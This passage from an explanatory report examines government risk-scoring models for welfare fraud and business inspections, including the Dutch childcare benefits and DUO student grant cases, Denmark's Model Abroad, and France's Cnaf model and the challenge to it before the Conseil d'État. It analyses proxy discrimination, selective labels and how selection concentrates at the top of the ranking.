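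Suppose 2% of both fluent Dutch speakers and people with poor Dutch commit fraud, but 3% of the fluent speakers and 8% of the others make an honest mistake. A model trained on both kinds of violation scores people with poor Dutch as twice as risky, because their combined rate is 10% rather than 5%. That score is accurate if the agency wants to find and correct errors. But if the agency reads it as a suspicion of fraud, it wrongly treats people with poor Dutch as more dishonest than fluent speakers.

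The response to a high score should therefore match the label. In Rotterdam, investigators searched one mother's laundry, counted toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), by an advisory committee of the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, recommends instead that cities use welfare reviews to help people get their claims right and do not immediately punish mistakes. The committee would then allow more variables, because selection would do people less harm.

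Training a model only on proven fraud would not necessarily be better. A bank can phone a customer to ask whether a card payment was genuine, but Amnesty International points out that establishing intent in a benefit case can take years and a court judgment. Proven cases would be few, and they would partly reflect which suspects investigators had pursued hardest. It is usually easier to establish that an agency paid too much than that someone lied, but an agency that trains a model to predict overpayments should not call the result a fraud score.

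### How far random checks can be trusted

If earlier officials' choices distort the labels, one remedy is to learn from randomly selected checks. Amnesty International objects that this removes only the bias in who gets checked, because social inequality still affects how people behave and how officials record that behavior. In its view, a random sample therefore cannot be treated as the truth when judging a profile.

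This objection is partly right. Suppose that 10% of claims in each of two groups contain an error, but officials check one group less closely and find only six out of ten errors there, compared with nine out of ten in the other. Even a perfect random sample will then show error rates of 6% and 9%. The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate found careless checks when they reviewed randomly selected tax returns. The definition of an error matters too. Rotterdam's two random samples produced rates of 21% and 30%, perhaps because they covered different years or counted different outcomes. But an agency can measure such problems, for instance by having a second official repeat some checks without knowing the first result.

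Other parts of the objection concern fairness more than accuracy. If complicated rules cause single parents to make more mistakes, a random sample can accurately show that they do, but responding with more checks instead of simpler rules may be unfair. Amnesty also argues that patterns in random samples should count as spurious unless a tested theory explains their cause. That standard is too strict for prediction, since a stable pattern can help find errors even if nobody knows its cause. This does not mean that an agency may hold the pattern against a particular person.

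Amnesty's own example shows how random samples can help test selection criteria. DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, had used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home to select students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents. Algorithm Audit tested these criteria statistically and found no support for using the first two, which was enough to discredit them. Distance had predictive value, but Algorithm Audit rejected it too because it was closely linked to migration background. The test alone could not have justified the profile.

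## Nationality and the variables that stand in for it

Some agencies have openly used nationality to choose whom to check. They usually had a reason to hold this information, because foreigners can often claim a benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But selection by nationality mainly affects ethnic minorities, so courts and regulators examine it closely. If an agency deletes nationality from its model, other variables may have much the same effect.

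### The Dutch childcare benefits model

About 583,000 households in the Netherlands received childcare benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax office's benefits department paid parents first and checked their claims later, which left the system open to abuse. From 2011 politicians wanted the department to do more about fraud. The pressure grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

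The department used a risk classification model to pick applications for staff to examine. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). An official then reviewed the application by hand, but Amnesty's 2021 investigation of the affair found that this official had no information about why the score was high. An official who does not know the reason cannot discount a score that rests on nationality, and may read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as confirmation that the application is suspect.

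The department stopped payments to families and demanded back thousands of euros, sometimes a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. Parents fell into debt or went bankrupt, and some lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent. Much of this harm came from the harsh recovery rules, which applied to Dutch citizens too, but the model made parents of other nationalities more likely to face them. Parents also got into trouble through a separate team, which looked for organised fraud and investigated groups of parents together.

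The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the department had broken data protection law by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model, and using nationality in its search for organised fraud. The authority also classed the last two practices as discriminatory, because the department had no objective justification for them.

News coverage tended to merge these findings. An Associated Press report in the Columbia Basin Herald (2020) said that the tax office had targeted citizens for investigation because they had dual nationality. Government auditors did find that staff had looked up second nationalities in organised-fraud cases. But the risk model's indicator was whether someone was Dutch at all, and the authority did not list the storage of second nationalities among the discriminatory practices. The tax office should have removed its second-nationality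 records in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

Nationality had some relevance to the benefit, since a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence. The authority still found its use in the model unnecessary, because less intrusive data would have been enough. Residence status is an obvious candidate. A German nurse with a right to live in Rotterdam is as entitled to the benefit as her Dutch neighbour, but an indicator for Dutch citizenship has the same value for her as for a foreigner with no right to stay.

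These facts took a long time to establish. After a tip in April 2017, the authority asked the tax office about its practices. In July, the tax office replied that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the head of the benefits department admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. Without that admission, a parent would have had little chance of proving discrimination from outside.

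Other inquiries looked beyond nationality. In 2017 the national ombudsman found that the department had been disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later concluded that it had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and crossed them. After a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, the government resigned in January 2021. The government also set up a scheme that gave affected parents a fixed €30,000 without first calculating each family's losses. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The government then told parliament that it no longer processed second nationalities, and processed a first nationality only where this was necessary and had a legal basis (Tweede Kamer).

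### The Danish model for residence abroad

Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, has used citizenship to help find people who move abroad without telling it and continue to receive a pension or child benefit, a purpose to which citizenship is more closely related. Agreements between countries make such moves fairly easy to check within the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. For other countries, the authority uses a system called Model Abroad.

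Model Abroad estimates how strong a person's ties are to each foreign country, compared with those of other recipients. Amnesty International obtained partly redacted documents that list citizenship, entries and exits, income, property, bank accounts and an unknown spouse among the inputs. The documents state that foreign ties do not directly indicate fraud. But staff agreed to concentrate on people with medium or strong ties outside the EEA, and to select those among them with the most puzzling living conditions. Foreign ties therefore determine which people staff choose from, even if staff use another criterion to make the final choice.

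Staff had tested this approach on earlier investigations and found it sensible, but that evidence is weak because of the selective labels problem. Officials also gave a plausible reason for looking at citizenship. They told Amnesty that foreign pensioners have a larger incentive to move away, often because they have family in their home country.

Amnesty considers the use of citizenship to be direct discrimination and argues that the authority could rely on simpler facts, such as tax residence. But tax residence may miss the people the model is meant to find, because someone who leaves without telling anyone may remain a tax resident on paper. Records of entries and exits are better evidence, and they apply equally to Danish and Thai pensioners who winter in Thailand.

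In its reply, the authority said ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad. The system selects someone only if that person has weak or no ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties elsewhere. Citizenship has a low weight and cannot by itself count as more than a weak tie. This makes the model less crude than the Dutch one, but a variable with a low weight can still decide the outcome for people close to the cut-off.

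According to Amnesty, as cited in an AFP report in Fortune, *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024), 90% of the cases opened because of Model Abroad turned out not to be fraudulent. The result was similar for the authority's data unit as a whole, which picked nearly 50,000 cases in 2022, of which 8% ended in some form of penalty (Pulitzer Center). The unit's head points out that a person always looks at the data before deciding anything and that recipients can appeal.

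The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the cases without fraud include honest mistakes that still led to overpayments, and how often random checks would find fraud. If random checks would find it in 1% of cases, a model that finds it in 10% would be a considerable improvement. According to GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account of its research, the authority refused to take part in a joint audit and said it had no demographic data on the people it scored. It also said that it overwrites its lists of high-risk cases. But since citizenship is an input to Model Abroad, the authority could at least count the foreign citizens on each list before overwriting it.

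### Why deleting nationality may change little

A proxy variable carries information about a protected ground without naming it. A postcode can reveal a good deal about ethnic origin in a segregated city, as Rotterdam's language variables did for its welfare recipients. If nationality is removed from a model, the model can still recover much of the same pattern from such variables, even though nobody designed it to identify foreigners.

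Suppose a benefit agency has 10,000 recipients, of whom 2,000 are foreign nationals. Its past checks found errors in 20% of foreign nationals' claims and 10% of citizens' claims. 90% of foreign nationals have a bank account abroad, compared with 2.5% of citizens. Within each nationality, people with and without a foreign account make errors equally often. The table shows each group's score when the model includes both nationality and foreign accounts, and after the agency deletes nationality.

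| | Bank account abroad | No bank account abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | 1,800 people: 20% before, 19% after | 200 people: 20% before, 10.3% after |
| Citizens | 200 people: 10% before, 19% after | 7,800 people: 10% before, 10.3% after |

Without nationality, the model gives all 2,000 people with an account abroad the same score of 19%, because 380 of them have an error. Removing nationality changes scores substantially for the 400 people whose banking is unusual for their nationality, and barely for the other 9,600.

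The agency can check 200 people and draws them by lot from those with the highest score. With nationality in the model, all 200 are foreign nationals. Without it, about 180 are foreign nationals and 20 are citizens. A foreign national's chance of a check falls from 10% to 9%, while a citizen's rises from zero to 0.25%. The agency can truthfully say that its model does not use nationality, but it still checks foreign nationals 36 times as often as citizens.

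After the deletion, a citizen and a foreign national with the same kind of bank account receive the same score, which matters for the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. But the 200 citizens with accounts abroad now receive a higher risk score only because their banking resembles that of foreign nationals.

A single proxy is rarely this strong in practice, but a model can combine several weaker ones. A model can also disadvantage a minority without learning anything about errors. Another Danish model, Really Single, looks for people who claim a single person's supplement while living with a partner. It uses facts such as the size of the home to find households that differ from most others. Amnesty International cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people in the Danish majority lived with children and grandchildren, compared with 22% of older people from Turkey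 and 41% of those from Pakistan. A household that is ordinary among Pakistani families can therefore count as unusual in a model that compares it with the whole country.

### The Dutch student grant checks

The profile that DUO used to check Dutch student grants shows that a few simple criteria can act as proxies without machine learning. Students received a larger grant if they lived away from their parents. The profile scored vocational students higher than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and students registered close to their parents higher than those further away. A high score made a check and a home visit more likely. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students for fraud between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service.

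Nationality and ethnic origin did not appear in the profile, but students with a migration background more often attend vocational schools and more often live near their parents. The first public warning came in 2023, when journalists asked lawyers about students they had defended against DUO and learned that nearly all had a migration background. This was a reason to investigate further, but it did not measure the disparity among all students, since those who hire a lawyer may differ from the others.

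The government then commissioned a review from the consultancy PwC, which found that DUO had selected students with a migration background more often. In March 2024 the education minister acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. Algorithm Audit, which had tested the profile's three criteria, used national statistics to examine its effects and found that students with a non-European background received high scores more often. The higher scores followed from education, age and distance, as the profile did not include background as a criterion.

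The data protection authority also concluded that DUO had no objective justification for its risk factors. According to DataGuidance, the authority objected that DUO directly distinguished between students. The minister spoke of indirect discrimination. The two descriptions are compatible because DUO openly treated vocational students differently from university students, which indirectly disadvantaged students with a migration background.

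In November 2024 the Dutch government set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 current and former students, including those who really had been living with their parents. Under the German lawyers' view of the hypothetical fraud case, by contrast, a claimant selected by a discriminatory model must still repay a benefit he was not entitled to. The Dutch solution is generous to some people who broke the rules, but it spares the others from having to prove, years later, where they lived as students.

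### When a proxy is also informative

Proxies are hard to remove when they also help to predict misuse, as DUO's distance criterion did. A student who rents a room two streets from the family home has less reason to move than one who studies at the other end of the country, and can more easily pretend to have moved. Neither point depends on ethnic origin. Household size presents the same difficulty in Denmark. Officials said they would be suspicious of twenty adults registered in a two-room flat. That is reasonable, but a model that gives weight to crowding will also select large families who cannot afford more space.

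Removing every variable that correlates with nationality is therefore a poor solution. Almost everything about a household correlates with it to some extent, including income, rent and number of children, so an agency that removed all of these would have little left to predict with. Accepting every variable that improves the prediction is no better. Once nationality is removed, the bank account in the invented example also improves the prediction, but only because it correlates with nationality.

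### Testing whether a variable earns its place

An agency can separate these two effects by comparing people of the same nationality. In the invented example, citizens with an account abroad have an error rate of 10%, the same as citizens without one. The account is therefore only a proxy for nationality, and the agency should drop it. If the rate were 20% among citizens with an account and 10% among those without, the account would help predict errors even after accounting for nationality, perhaps because it makes undeclared income easier to hide. The agency should then check whether the same holds among foreign nationals.

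The agency needs randomly selected cases for this comparison to avoid the selective labels problem, but a random sample of 1,000 recipients would contain only about 20 citizens with an account abroad. If four of them had an error, the estimated rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 44%. The agency would have to randomly select more cases from this group before it could conclude anything.

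The agency can then compare the model with and without the variable, as the necessity test requires. But testing variables one at a time can mislead. If postcode and language both reveal nationality, the model can use one in place of the other, so removing either alone appears not to change the gap. The agency needs to remove related variables together, as Elzayn and colleagues did with six variables in their simulated tax audits.

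Sometimes the agency can find a substitute closer to the rule. Residence status can replace nationality where the law requires lawful residence, and travel records can replace citizenship where the question is whether someone has left. If no substitute works and the variable does find additional errors, the agency still has to decide whether they justify the extra checks on one group. Someone could reasonably disagree with Algorithm Audit's rejection of the distance criterion, because distance bears directly on the rule. But DUO lacked the evidence to make that argument, because it had adopted the criterion without measuring either its benefit or its effect on minorities.

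Dutch institutions have since asked agencies for such evidence before they profile anyone. In February 2025, the national human rights institute published a framework, focused particularly on race and nationality, for assessing risk profiles (PONT Data&Privacy's *New review framework against discrimination by risk profiling* (2025)). In May 2026, a State Commission on discrimination went further and called for a halt to current profiling (the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026)). If the government still considers profiling necessary in future, the commission wants it to prove first that the method is effective.

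### How two Dutch agencies handle the problem

Agencies do not find these tests easy to apply. In *Addressing discrimination in algorithmic profiling*, published in the European Journal of Social Security, Haitsma (2025) examined two Dutch social security agencies, which asked not to be named. Between September and December 2024, he read internal documents and interviewed 31 people, including data analysts, lawyers and managers. Both agencies select people with fixed rules, and one also uses trained models that score thousands of clients every month.

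At the agency that uses only rules, data analysts compare the selected group with others by nationality, birth abroad, residence abroad, gender and age. They cannot compare by ethnicity because the agency has no such data and is not allowed to collect it. Nobody has told the analysts how large a difference is acceptable. One analyst said that "there will always be bias" and that it was unclear when this becomes unacceptable, so the decision may end up with senior management. Lawyers try to imagine what a criterion would do in practice and consider whether they could justify the result.

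The agency with trained models does not allow its selections to use nationality, age, gender or sexual orientation. Staff found this kind of rule easy to follow but had trouble detecting indirect discrimination without data for testing. Deleting sensitive information prevents the model from using nationality directly, but it can also leave the agency unable to see whether a proxy has taken its place. A head of department complained that a practice that is not discrimination today could become discrimination later.

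Haitsma found that both agencies examined trained models more thoroughly than simple rules. Their algorithm policies were written with trained models in mind, and staff were still working out how the rules fitted in. Only employees assessed the rules, while clients and other outsiders also helped assess trained models. He sees no good reason for this difference. The student grant affair is evidence for his view, because DUO's profile was a simple set of rules. An agency that reserves its strictest review for trained models could approve the same three criteria again.

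The study describes procedures and not their results, so it cannot show whether either agency's selections still disadvantage a minority. Both agencies had tried their new ethical assessments only once. Haitsma suggests parliament could require agencies to report on how they manage discrimination risks in rules as well as in trained models. These reports would let agencies learn from each other's mistakes, which they now do only occasionally, and would give courts and claimants something to examine.

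## From risk scores to a list of people to check

Agencies check the people at the top of the ranking, so a proxy variable that raises a minority's average score only slightly can still cause a large difference in selection rates.

### Small differences grow at the top

In an invented example, an agency scores a whole population, and 18% of the people belong to a group that scores higher on average. Scores follow a bell curve both within the group and among everyone else, with most people near the average. The group's average is half a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher. The two curves overlap so much that 31% of the group score below the average for everyone else. The table shows what happens as the agency checks fewer people.

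| Whom the agency checks | Group's share of those checked | Selection rate, group | Selection rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Top 20% of scores | 30% | 33% | 17% |
| Top 5% of scores | 37% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Top 1% of scores | 44% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

The group's share rises because a bell curve thins out faster the further you go from its average. To reach the top 1%, people outside the group have to score about 2.5 standard deviations above their own average, which seven in 1,000 do. People in the group have to score only about 2.0 above theirs, which 25 in 1,000 do. If the agency loses staff and cuts its checks from 5% of the population to 1%, it will check fewer members of the group, but they will make up a larger share of the people it checks.

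Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) derived a formula for this effect in *The Accuracy Trap*. In their model, a person's score is ρZ + √(1 − ρ²)ε, where Z is the person's true risk, ε is random noise, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely scores follow true risk. Let D be the higher-risk group's selection rate divided by the other group's. When the cut-off t is high, D grows roughly in proportion to exp(t · ρ · Δ), where Δ is the gap between the groups' average risks. Because ρ is multiplied by t, a more accurate model increases inequality most when the agency can do few checks, which means a high t. The table above assumes ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, the higher-risk group would make up about 30% of the top 1%, because noise makes the two groups' scores more similar.

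Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in two real sets of scores, to which they added artificial noise. One set covered 583 families known to a child welfare agency in Toronto, and the other predicted which American breast cancer patients would die within five years. The cancer scores averaged 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for white patients. With places for only 5% of patients, selecting patients by score would pick 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. Both data sets concern who gets help first, but the same arithmetic applies when choosing whom to check.

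### How the French family benefits model works

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, has published unusually detailed figures on this kind of concentration. Its local offices pay family allowances, housing aid, a minimum income and other benefits to 13.8 million households. A model gives each household a score between 0 and 1 every month. The scores cover 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, according to a court application that Amnesty International (2024) published in English.

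The local offices carried out 166,000 checks in 2024 because of the model, according to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). That was less than 1% of all their checks, but this share understates the model's importance because 92% of all checks were automatic corrections made after comparing data with other public bodies. The model accounted for 46% of the 91,000 on-site checks, the most intrusive kind.

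The model predicts overpayments that total at least €600 and last at least six months. In a random sample of 12,000 files, 18% contained an overpayment of this size and duration. Honest mistakes count as much as fraud, and only 7% of the model's checks led to a finding of fraud. Cnaf left out underpayments because most of them are corrected without a check. After two years, 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected, compared with 60% of overpayments. Cnaf did not test how a threshold of €1,000 would change who ranks highest, because this would have required building a new model.

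Cnaf calculates the scores with logistic regression, a common kind of weighted-sum model. It works with odds, the chance of an overpayment divided by the chance of none, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. The formula is p / (1 − p) = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where p is the score, the x's are the variables and the b's are their weights. If a household has characteristic x₁, the model multiplies its odds by exp(b₁), which statisticians call the odds ratio.

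Suppose the rest of a household's file gives it a 10% risk. In one part of the 2026 model, receiving more than €250 a month from the activity bonus, a supplement for low-paid workers, multiplies the odds by 2.7, raising the risk to 23%. Total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month multiply the odds by another 1.5, raising the risk to 31%. Answering a question about maintenance payments in the quarterly income declaration multiplies them by a further 1.9, raising the risk to 46%. This ratio is the same whether or not the household receives maintenance, so the variable probably identifies people who have to file declarations more than people who have separated.

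### Single parents at the top of the ranking

The model has no variable for single parenthood, but single parents often have several of the characteristics that raise a score. Most of the figures in this table come from Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the agency's ethics committee. The share of all files is calculated from the group's other figures. Large overpayments occur in 31% of single parents' files and 18% of all files.

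| | Single parents' share |
|---|---|
| All files | about 16% |
| Files with a large overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, 2018 model | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

Single parents had large overpayments about twice as often as other households but were about five times as likely to have a risk score in the top 1%.

A perfect model would not produce such a difference. If Cnaf knew exactly which files contained a large overpayment and drew its checks from those, 27% of the checks would fall on single parents. If it drew at random from all files, 16% would. The real model's accuracy lies between these two, yet it concentrates checks on single parents more than either, because it ranks households by how much they resemble others with overpayments, and single parents resemble them in several ways at once. The conclusion that accuracy increases inequality holds when a model ranks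 people by their level of risk. With a yes-or-no target, however, inequality would eventually fall again as the model approached perfect prediction. No realistic benefits model is likely to come that close.

Cnaf's working group also examined whether the variable for the parents' employment directly disadvantages single parents. It concluded that the variable does not, because 98% of single parents fall into the reference category, which has an odds ratio of 1. But the reference category is only the baseline for comparison, and couples in which both partners work have an odds ratio of 0.8. A working single parent's odds are therefore 1.25 times those of such a couple with an otherwise identical file. Couples in which the claimant's partner has no job fare worse than single parents, with an odds ratio of 1.3.

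### The 2018 and 2026 versions

The 2018 version, which local offices used from late 2019, was built on data from October 2015 to March 2017. Cnaf replaced it in January 2026 because benefit rules had changed and because the agency wanted to consider ethical risks from the start. Cnaf trained the new version on randomly selected checks from 2022 and 2023, which avoids the selective labels problem. It will keep this version fixed for several years, so the checks that result from it cannot start a feedback loop.

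For the new version, Cnaf excluded nationality, sex, address, previous checks and records of how people contact the agency. It accepted other sensitive variables only if benefit rules could explain their link to overpayments. Children's ages met this condition, since some benefits stop when a child reaches a certain age. Disability benefits also met it, but they did not improve the prediction enough to be included in the final model.

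The largest change follows from a reform that took effect across most of France in March 2025. People who claim the minimum income or the activity bonus now receive income declarations that already contain figures from employers and other bodies. Cnaf therefore built one model with 17 variables for the months before the reform and another with 11 for the months after it. The final score is the average of the two models' scores, weighted by the number of months each model covers. In September 2026, for example, the previous two years included six months before the reform and 18 after it. A household that scored 0.5 on the first model and 0.3 on the second had a final score of (6 × 0.5 + 18 × 0.3) / 24 = 0.35.

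A new variable covers people who correct the figures in their declarations. The model multiplies the odds by 2.9 if someone lowers their stated income in at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and no specialist reviews the changes. The variable is a strong predictor, as 48% of such files in the sample contained a large overpayment. But it also raises the score of someone who repeatedly corrects an employer's mistake, and people who know about it may hesitate to make corrections.

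In tests between April and July 2025, the new model for the months before the reform found large overpayments more often than the 2018 version, and the average overpayment was higher, according to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). The groups with the highest risk scores hardly changed. Single parents made up 43% of the top 5% of risk scores in both versions, and 40% in the model for the months after the reform. Cnaf attributes this similarity to the benefit system, which has much the same general structure as in 2018. Careful selection of variables therefore did little to reduce the concentration of single parents at the top, though the simpler declarations may have helped a little.

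### How officials use the ranking

Local officials receive a list of files sorted from highest to lowest score, but they do not have to follow its order. They also consider other information and plan their visits to reduce travel. After a check prompted by the model, they used to wait at least 12 or 18 months before the next one. Since March 2026, the minimum has been 24 months.

According to the working group, officials check almost all files in the top 1%. Yet 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more went unchecked for 12 months. The minutes contain no explanation for the difference, but both figures can be right if far more than 1% of files reach 0.9, or if the first figure leaves out people whom officials had recently checked.

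Below 0.9, the chance of a check still depends strongly on the score. Within a year, officials checked 28% of files with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, 54% of those between 0.7 and 0.8, and 60% of those between 0.8 and 0.9. These figures are from Cnaf, as reported by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh in *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief for organisations suing the agency. He objects that the figures combine all local offices, although each has its own cut-off, and do not distinguish between kinds of check.

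Officials' discretion does not seem to spread the checks more evenly across groups. An internal Cnaf study from October 2025 compared groups' shares of the top 5% of scores with their shares of the checks that the model prompted in 2024. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh notes that the two shares were about the same for most groups. This is probably because officials mostly choose among files with high scores, so they can spare some of these people but seldom see anyone else's file. Cnaf told its ethics committee that without the model, officials might rely entirely on their own criteria, which could also be biased.

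The ranking can influence a check after it has begun. A 2016 study commissioned by Cnaf found that officials tended to presume fraud when a file had been selected. One official said that some colleagues felt they had to find something, because there must be a reason they were there. An inspector with this attitude may question a single mother more aggressively than her file justifies.

Cnaf expects to do more checks based on the model as the 2025 reform makes other checks unnecessary. The working group noted that this would make the checks less concentrated. If officials checked the top 5% of files instead of the top 1%, single parents' share of the checks would fall from about half to between 40% and 43%. But the number of single-parent households checked would rise from roughly 70,000 to almost 300,000.

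### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, for example where national law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. The article appears not to cover systems in which officials decide whom to check.

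The EU Court of Justice made this less certain in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks (C-634/21). The court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. In that case, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time, so having a bank employee at the end of the process did not by itself rule out an automated decision.

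The organisations suing Cnaf argue that its scores meet the same conditions. A computer calculates them, and a higher score makes a check much more likely. Cnaf replies that the relevant decision is whether to open a check, which an official makes without seeing the score itself. It cites the 37% of very high scorers who went unchecked as evidence that officials choose whom to check.

In a later brief, *Mémoire en observations*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh responds that hiding the number makes little difference when the list is sorted by score. He adds that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, Cnaf could not claim to need it. This is a good answer to any suggestion that the score hardly matters, but a score can be useful without determining what officials do. The comparison with SCHUFA is strongest for the top 1%, almost all of whom officials check, and weaker for people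 with a score of 0.75, who have about an even chance of being checked.

The two sides also disagree about whether a check affects people significantly. Cnaf says a check merely requires someone to answer an official's questions. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, rejected this view because checks cause worry, intrude on private life and can make people feel under suspicion. An official who visits someone's home can examine documents there and question neighbours. The answer may depend on the kind of check, since a request for one missing document is easier to regard as insignificant.

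### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul Cnaf's refusal to abandon the model (case no. 498440). They included the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International's French branch and a disability organisation. Ten more groups, including trade unions and a movement of single mothers, later joined the case. The claimants rely on article 22 and discrimination law, and also argue that processing so much personal data is out of proportion to the results.

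French law gives the claimants an advantage that those in many other countries lack, because its 26 protected grounds include family situation and particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation. Selecting people because they are poor can therefore be discrimination. The claimants regard any variable linked to a protected ground as directly discriminatory if its odds ratio is above 1. Their examples include receiving the minimum income and having a child over 19 at home.

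Cnaf acknowledges that some variables reflect people's economic situation, but considers them necessary because many benefits depend on income. It also says it needs household information to calculate benefits correctly. The claimants answer that using a fact to calculate someone's benefit is different from using it to choose whom to check. They are right that the first use does not automatically justify the second. But as with proxies for nationality, removing every such variable would leave very little of the model.

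To argue indirect discrimination, the claimants rely mainly on Cnaf's internal study. It found that single parents, especially single mothers, were overrepresented among the highest scores of both the old and the new model. The same was true of families that receive an allowance for a disabled child and households in which the benefit claimant or their partner comes from outside the EU, although the new model uses neither disability benefits nor nationality. Cnaf disputes that the study is reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh points out that the study covers all benefit claimants in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result.

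Cnaf's broader defence is that any way of selecting files burdens someone. Selecting at random, or choosing the households that receive the most in benefits, would lead to more checks on people with no income at all, who make fewer mistakes than people with low and changing incomes because they have less to declare. This is a fair objection to the idea that a simpler method would harm nobody, but it does not show that the model passes the necessity test. Cnaf plans to compare the new model's results with both a random draw and a selection by benefit amount.

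In her opinion of 3 October 2025, the ombudsman accepted that managing public money and fighting fraud are legitimate aims, but found that Cnaf had not provided enough information to show that checking some protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate. She concluded that Cnaf had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says the opinion confirms serious discrimination, which goes further than the ombudsman did. Her conclusion depends on Cnaf having the burden of proof, and her opinion does not bind the court.

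Cnaf denies that it has this burden. It argues that the burden shifts to the defendant only when identified victims sue, and the claimants are organisations. The claimants cite rulings in which the EU Court of Justice applied the rule without an identified victim, starting with *Feryn* in 2008. The working group of Cnaf's own ethics committee noted in November 2025 that it was up to the agency to show that its models do not discriminate.

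The new version of the model complicates the case because the refusal the claimants are challenging concerned the old one. Cnaf published the new version's source code on 15 January 2026, but by the end of that month the claimants still did not have the 2018 version's odds ratios. They have asked the court to end the use of the new version from January 2026 even if it finds the earlier refusal lawful. They also want the court to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would guide courts in every member state. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no judgment or referral had become public by early December.

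## Selecting firms and sectors for inspection

Inspectorates rank firms by risk much as benefit agencies rank households. The firm bears the burden of an inspection, but most of the benefit goes to other people, such as diners, workers or neighbours. An authority can therefore treat people unequally by inspecting some places too rarely or others too often.

### How sector bias arises

If inspectors visit building sites far more often than offices, building sites will fill the list of known violations, as East did in the example of the two districts. Comparing hit rates corrects for the number of visits, but not for how easy violations are to find. A missing guard rail is visible from the street, but unpaid overtime at a law firm may only be found after days of comparing emails with time sheets. Inspectors on a short visit will usually find nothing, and the firm will look compliant.

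Firm size matters for a similar reason. An inspector can check a café in a morning, while a company with 30 sites and its own lawyers can occupy a team for months. An inspectorate that tries to find as many violations as possible per day of staff time will therefore tend to choose small firms, just as ranking tax audits by yield per dollar spent leads to audits of low earners. An inspection is also a greater burden on a small firm relative to its size, because the owner may have to close for the day.

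Other selection methods leave small firms out. From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose many of its inspections from a survey of workplaces in hazardous industries. The survey covered only workplaces with at least 40 employees until 2009, and at least 20 after that, so a sawmill with 15 workers could not be chosen from it, however dangerous it was. Smaller employers are also less likely to report injuries, so they can look safer than they are.

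### Equal treatment between competitors

Firms can rarely rely on a protected ground, so their main interest is in being treated like their competitors. Suppose two bakeries sell to the same shops, and only one pays for equipment to control flour dust, which can explode. If no inspector ever visits the other bakery, it can sell its bread more cheaply, and the first loses business because it obeys the law. Germany's constitutional court objected to the tax on interest for much the same reason. Competitors therefore need violations to be equally likely to be detected more than they need an equal number of visits. An inspectorate can visit a bakery with a bad record every year and a well-run one every five years, as long as neither can count on violations going undetected.

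Industry is a legitimate criterion when the hazard differs. Sawmills injure more people than offices do, and the two don't compete with each other. But an inspectorate should have evidence of the difference beyond its own past inspections. OSHA used a national survey of about 200,000 workplaces across all private industries, and its inspectors had never visited most of those workplaces. Even good evidence goes out of date. The statistics bureau stopped updating its list of high-hazard industries in 2003, but OSHA went on using that year's edition.

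### Restaurant inspections in Chicago

In 2015, Chicago's health department started using a model to decide the order of routine inspections at more than 15,000 food businesses. The city published the code and training data, which allowed Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic to write the first independent analysis, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019).

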